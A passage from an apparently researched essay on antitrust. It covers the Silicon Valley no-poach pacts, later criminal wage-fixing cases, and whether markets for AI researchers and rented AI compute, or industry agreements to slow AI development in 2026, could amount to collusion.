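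The comparison has weaknesses. Glassdoor's users choose whether to report their pay, although the average salaries they give are close to those in government surveys. The data begin in 2007, when several pacts were already in force, so the estimate depends entirely on what happened after they ended. Apple and Google grew very quickly in those years and might have raised pay faster than Cisco anyway. The comparison with Amazon and Microsoft would understate the harm if the pacts also lowered pay at companies that hadn't joined them, as Gibson's model predicts under some conditions.

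The Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction*, a summary of the research, converts the estimate to a loss of about 28,000 dollars per worker over five years and at least 3.1 billion in total. The companies paid 435 million dollars across the two settlements, or 14 per cent of that total. This percentage understates the penalty, because Gibson's total covers about 109,000 people and Koh's class had 64,000. If each of the 64,000 lost 28,000 dollars, their loss was 1.8 billion, and the settlements returned about a quarter of it. On either figure, the companies probably saved more than they paid.

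### Criminal cases since 2016

The government could have prosecuted the Silicon Valley pacts as crimes but did not. In 2016 the Department of Justice and the FTC warned personnel managers that they would treat naked no-poach and wage-fixing agreements as crimes from then on. The agencies updated this guidance in January 2025.

Prosecutors then lost a series of cases. They withdrew one indictment in Texas, and a judge in Connecticut acquitted the defendants in *United States v. Patel*, which concerned aerospace engineers. McDermott's *DOJ Secures Conviction in a Criminal Antitrust Labor Market Trial* lists both outcomes. The cases failed mainly because prosecutors lacked evidence that the defendants had reached a final agreement, according to A&O Shearman's *In-Home Nursing Agency Executive Convicted By Nevada Federal Jury* (2025).

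The first victory at trial came in April 2025, when a jury convicted Eduardo Lopez of conspiring to fix the wages of home nurses in Las Vegas. It also convicted him of fraud for selling his company without telling the buyer about the investigation. A judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison, fined him $550,000 and ordered him to pay $2.5 million in restitution. The law firm Weil points out that all of the restitution was for the buyer and none for the nurses. Lopez appealed. The Department of Justice's *Answering Brief for the United States* (2026), filed on 27 July, defends the conviction and cites recorded conversations and a confession to the FBI.

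Few prosecutors will have evidence that good. Lopez had also fixed wages, which is easier to explain to a jury than a promise not to call another company's employees. The National Law Review describes the department's no-poach prosecutions as largely unsuccessful. Still, an executive who made Jobs's request today would risk prison, and the emails would help prove the agreement.

### A cartel of companies that sold different things

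Intel made processors, Pixar made films and Intuit sold tax and accounting software. These companies competed for engineers but mostly not for customers, so concentration in a product market can't explain why they colluded. They didn't control the market for engineers either, since Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco were all hiring. Gibson notes that the department still saw market concentration as a contributor, because it made coordination easier. But the 2010 complaint contains no market shares.

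Personal ties explain the agreements better than market concentration does. Steve Jobs had run Pixar as well as Apple. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive, sat on Apple's board from 2006 to 2009. Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, sat on Google's board. Bill Campbell, the chairman of Intuit, was an Apple director and an adviser to Google's founders. Only the pact between Apple and Adobe had no obvious personal tie behind it, but Apple was able to threaten Adobe instead. The case is therefore good evidence that a few executives who know and trust each other can collude easily, but weak evidence that collusion follows when a handful of companies dominate a product.

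### The market for AI researchers

The Longterm Wiki claims that conditions in the labour market for AI research are "structurally identical" to those of 2005–2009. The two markets do have similarities. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, they want the same small group of specialists, and several of them are partners. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Partners have legitimate reasons to promise not to recruit from each other's project teams, but they can later extend such a promise to all employees.

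But the companies have been bidding against each other for staff in public. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman may have exaggerated, but Meta did hire several OpenAI researchers that summer and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its new AI lab. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had left to help found a rival, Thinking Machines Lab. Relations between the executives are also worse than in Jobs's circle. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, has sued OpenAI.

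This makes a general truce among the AI companies very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a pact between two of them. In Silicon Valley, only five of the 15 possible pairs among the six companies had an agreement, and Google kept hiring from all the other defendants. A pact today would be most likely between an investor and the laboratory it funds, and bidding between Meta and OpenAI is no evidence either way about that. High pay also strengthens the motive, because the more a company has to offer to keep a researcher, the more it would save if a rival stopped trying to recruit its staff.

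The number of employers and the motive are similar, but the personal ties are weaker and the legal risk is greater, so "structurally identical" is too strong.

No public lawsuit or government complaint appears to accuse AI companies of a no-poach agreement. In the closest case, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down AI development, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The lack of a hiring case is only mildly reassuring, because Apple and Adobe had kept their pact secret for almost four years when a whistleblower prompted the government's investigation.

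## Does the market for AI compute meet the same conditions?

The Longterm Wiki makes much the same argument about computing power as it does about researchers, that coordination is a real risk because present conditions resemble those of past cartels. Ozzie Gooen, who runs the small non-profit Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, started the wiki as an experiment. Language models write all of its pages, and he warns that any percentage without a citation may be the model's guess.

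### The wiki's argument and its errors

The argument appears in the Longterm Wiki's *Compute Concentration*, a page edited in February 2026. It comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Five or six US companies control 80 to 90 per cent of the compute that trains the most advanced AI models.
2. Joint ventures, equity stakes and a shared dependence on Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, carry information between these companies and align their incentives.
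3. Small groups of dominant companies colluded for years under similar conditions in DRAM, LCD panels and Silicon Valley hiring.
4. The owners of AI compute may therefore coordinate too, by agreement, by watching each other or through their business ties.

According to the page, none of this is inevitable. That caveat makes the conclusion hard to dispute, because a few sellers could collude in almost any market. It would be more useful to know whether the risk is higher in the market for AI compute than in other concentrated industries.

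The page's table of precedents has two mistakes. It lists Micron among the companies that paid $730 million in DRAM fines, but Micron received leniency and paid no fine. Elpida paid the remaining share. The table also lists $415 million under "Fines" for the no-poach agreements, but four employers paid that money to their staff in a private class action. The government's case ended without a fine.

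Correcting these figures doesn't undermine the argument. A bigger problem is that the precedents don't fit the third premise very well. The DRAM cartel had at least ten members, and the Silicon Valley employers did not dominate the market for engineers.

### Who rents out AI compute

The figure of 80 to 90 per cent has little support. The page cites company earnings reports, which show how much each company spends but not its share of the world's training compute. Its figures for 2026 are $200 billion for Amazon, $185 billion for Alphabet, $145–150 billion for Microsoft, $115–135 billion for Meta, $50 billion for Oracle and at least $30 billion for xAI, now SpaceXAI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and the list does not show how much compute Chinese companies or smaller US firms have.

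Ownership is also a poor measure of who could fix prices. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle rent chips to other companies, while Meta and SpaceXAI built their data centres mainly for their own models. A company that doesn't rent out chips has no rental price to fix, and it could undermine a cartel by renting out its spare chips once the price was high enough.

Nobody appears to have published 2026 shares of the market for rented AI chips. The OECD names Google, Microsoft and Amazon as the main providers. Its *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on Competition in AI infrastructure* (2026) records somewhat different views from a December 2025 meeting of competition authorities. The economist Marc Bourreau described cloud computing as less concentrated than AI chips, with regional and specialised firms competing alongside the large ones. Japan's delegation agreed that there was competition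 but said a few global providers still had high shares of rented GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that most developers use to train AI). Korea's competition authority had studied its own cloud market and found no clear evidence of illegal conduct.

The wiki's spending figures give a rough idea of how hard a cartel would be to hold together. Among the four companies that rent out chips, Amazon accounts for about 34 per cent of the spending, Alphabet 32, Microsoft 25 and Oracle 9. If those were their shares of a cartel's profit, Oracle would need a d of about 0.91 to keep to the agreement. Even if customers signed new contracts every year, d would only equal the yearly weight of 0.9. The other three could leave Oracle out, and Microsoft, the smallest of them, would then need a d of about 0.72. Three-year contracts give 0.73, which is barely enough, and four-year contracts give only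 0.66. Oracle and the specialised firms could also take the cartel's customers.

Spending is only a stand-in for market share, and the formula assumes that a company that breaks the agreement can serve every customer. A cloud company whose chips are all in use can't take on more customers, so it has little to gain from undercutting its rivals. A price agreement would therefore be easy to keep during a shortage but nearly pointless, because scarcity already keeps the price up. An agreement to build fewer data centres would be worth much more to the companies.

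### What a shared supplier adds

Competitors in most industries share suppliers. As with the cement plants and their haulier, sharing a supplier becomes hub-and-spoke collusion only if the competitors also rely on one another. US lawyers call this link the rim of the wheel.

Nvidia would have to create that link, for instance by telling Microsoft how many chips Google had ordered for next year and promising that Google would hold back if Microsoft did. The wiki has no evidence of this. It cites Nvidia's decisions about who received scarce chips in 2023 and 2024, which show Nvidia's power over its customers but not an understanding among them.

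Helping cloud companies agree to restrict compute would also work against Nvidia's interests, because they would buy fewer chips. According to the OECD summary, Nvidia has formed partnerships with smaller cloud providers, which a cartel of large ones would want to keep out. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are trying to depend less on Nvidia by developing their own chips, and Google has started selling its latest one to outside customers. A common supplier makes its customers' costs more alike, which helps them agree on a price, but this effect weakens as each company installs more of its own chips.

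The equity stakes and joint ventures are more worrying. In January 2025, FTC staff published a study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. According to the OECD's summary, the staff worried that these partnerships could affect rivals' access to compute and engineers, make it costlier for developers to switch clouds, and give cloud companies sensitive information that others lack.

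Most of this concerns exclusion, where a company uses its position to keep rivals out, rather than collusion. Even the information passes mainly from a developer to its cloud provider, whereas a cartel needs information to pass between providers. A shared customer could pass it along. Anthropic, for example, rents compute from both Amazon and Google, and both have invested in it. But Anthropic pays for that compute, so it gains from making the two companies compete and would be an unlikely go-between for a price cartel.

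Owning part of a competitor can weaken competition even if the companies never communicate. If a cloud company owns a quarter of an AI developer and takes a customer worth $100 in profit from it, the cloud company loses $25 through its stake, so it has less reason to compete for that customer. Helena Perrone, another economist at the OECD meeting, raised this concern about cross-ownership in AI. It applies most directly to companies that sell AI models. None of the wiki's examples involves one of the three largest cloud companies owning a stake in another.

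### AI compute compared with memory chips and panels

The usual conditions for collusion give a mixed picture.

| Condition | DRAM and LCD cartels | Rented AI compute | Favours collusion over AI compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few sellers | At least ten in DRAM, six in LCD | Three large ones, then Oracle and smaller firms | Yes |
| Similar sellers | Several large makers in each | Large differences in spending, and some design their own chips | Weakly |
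| Interchangeable products | Standard chips and panels | Several clouds rent the same Nvidia chips, but software makes switching to other chips costly | Mainly for Nvidia chips |
| Visible prices | Members had to exchange price data | Public hourly rates, private deals for large customers | Only for small customers |
| Small, frequent sales | Repeated orders from computer makers | Hourly rental for some, commitments of several years for others | Only for small customers |
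| Difficult entry | Expensive factories | Heavy demands for capital, chips and power, though specialised firms compete | Partly |
| Weak buyers | No: Dell, HP, Apple and IBM | No for OpenAI or Anthropic, yes for start-ups | Only for small customers |
| Slow innovation | No: a new memory chip every two or three years | No: rapid change in chips and models | No |

The effect of switching costs is less obvious than the table suggests. They make products less interchangeable, but they also keep customers loyal, and Stigler found that loyal customers make cheating easier to detect. A cloud company that secretly cut its price would win few customers if they had to rewrite their software to switch.

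The table also shows that the DRAM makers colluded for four years despite strong buyers, fast innovation and a large membership. So a cartel can form in a market that fails several of the conditions, which is the best argument for taking the wiki's warning seriously. But the DRAM cartel had trouble keeping prices up, and even its limited success required members to exchange information constantly.

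The OECD considered the whole supply chain in 2025 and judged that the risk of collusion may be relatively low at the leading edge, because technology there changes quickly and many layers have one clear leader that can earn high profits legally from its own inventions. It expects a higher risk where products have matured and a few firms sell much the same thing. It cites Asmat's work on DRAM for this, so its judgement rests partly on the DRAM evidence and shouldn't count as separate support.

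For rented compute, this suggests that older Nvidia chips are the most likely target for collusion. Several clouds offer the same chip, and customers can compare hourly prices. But large clouds also face the most competition from smaller ones in older chips, and a new generation can quickly make those chips less valuable. The 16-megabit memory chip was in a similar position, and when the cartel cut its output, producers outside the cartel expanded theirs.

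The owners of AI compute could themselves be victims of collusion in other parts of the supply chain. Every chip for training AI in the cloud needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy memory from these companies, directly or inside finished chips, much as Dell and Hewlett-Packard did in 2000. The DRAM precedent fits this market far better than it fits cloud computing, because HBM is closely related to the product in that case and all three sellers belonged to the old cartel. The cloud companies may not fight hard against high memory prices, though, because if every cloud's costs rise together, each can pass much of the increase on to its customers.

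The OECD also warns about bid rigging in data centre construction, where competing firms agree beforehand who will win a contract and the others deliberately bid too high. Few builders can handle the largest projects, the designs are so specialised that a buyer may not know what a fair price is, and the rush to build leaves less time to check. The buyers would again be the cloud companies, along with governments that fund data centres. When the OECD published its assessment, no authority had completed an enforcement action directly about AI infrastructure, though several had reviewed mergers in the field.

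### Prices and investment so far

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, 77 per cent more than the $410 billion of the year before. This is hard to reconcile with an agreement among the owners of compute to limit supply, since they would then probably be building slowly.

The figure isn't conclusive, however. A cartel supplies less than its members would have if they had acted independently, and nobody knows how much that would be. LCD sales reached $70 billion a year while the panel makers were still meeting to fix prices. Some of the extra money pays for higher memory and chip prices rather than more hardware. The companies also keep part of the new capacity for their own models, so the supply available to rent may grow more slowly than the spending.

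GPU rental prices are also a poor test for collusion. Suppose cloud providers have 100,000 chips to rent, and customers want 130,000 at 2 dollars an hour. The price rises to 3 dollars, demand falls to 100,000, and every chip is rented. The price has risen by half without any collusion. A cartel could reach the same price by leaving chips idle or cancelling data centres that would have been profitable, so an investigator would need to look for evidence of either. Falling prices wouldn't rule out collusion, since DRAM prices often fell during the cartel. Public hourly rates also leave out the prices that the largest customers negotiate.

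The present building boom could make collusion more likely later. The DRAM makers began talking to each other when they had too much capacity. The OECD summary notes that shortages may help new suppliers, because customers become willing to try them and investors to fund them, but that conditions could change sharply if demand disappoints. The cloud companies would then have expensive idle chips and would be strongly tempted to undercut each other, so an agreement not to do so would be very valuable to them.

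### Lobbying, safety rules and the pace of development

The wiki suggests several ways the companies might coordinate, and predicts that compute prices will converge through public signals, shared analysts and parallel decisions. Without an agreement between the companies, this is conscious parallelism, which is legal. An analyst who passed one company's confidential plans to another would go beyond conscious parallelism. The plaintiffs in the pending case against the sugar refiners allege this kind of exchange.

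Joint lobbying is generally lawful in the United States. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, competitors may together ask the government for a law even if they want it to hurt their rivals. The main exception is for sham petitions, where a company uses the process itself to harass a competitor and doesn't care about the outcome.

Safety rules that only large companies can afford to follow would keep entrants out, but that is not price fixing. Companies that persuade a legislature to pass such a rule have not broken antitrust law. They have less protection when they write the rule themselves. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a private standards meeting to vote down a plastic rival, and the Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's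 AI Strategy* (2026) describes a White House accord of September 2026 in which several AI companies voluntarily agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards. *Allied Tube* could matter for that accord.

Companies can also break the law by agreeing to be no safer than the law requires. The European Commission fined carmakers that had worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to exceed the legal requirements. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* connects this case to AI. A shared safety standard is therefore less suspect if it sets a minimum that each company may exceed than if it limits how much any of them will do.

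The AI companies' most open discussion of coordination in 2026 has been about the pace of development. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. An agreement to slow down could count as a restriction on output under the Sherman Act, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver, while Sam Altman of OpenAI saw no need to wait for one. Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that in his personal view "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption, as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who was leading the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested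 that existing law already allows cooperation on safety and offered to meet any laboratory with concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which reports his remarks, adds that the agencies' 2014 policy on cybersecurity covers the exchange of technical threat data but doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop products. Subscribers sued the four companies that month. They accept that each company may slow down by itself and object only to an agreement, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The case is still at an early stage. Even if the subscribers prove an agreement, it would differ from a cartel in compute, because developers who trained models more slowly would need fewer chips, which would tend to lower rental prices.
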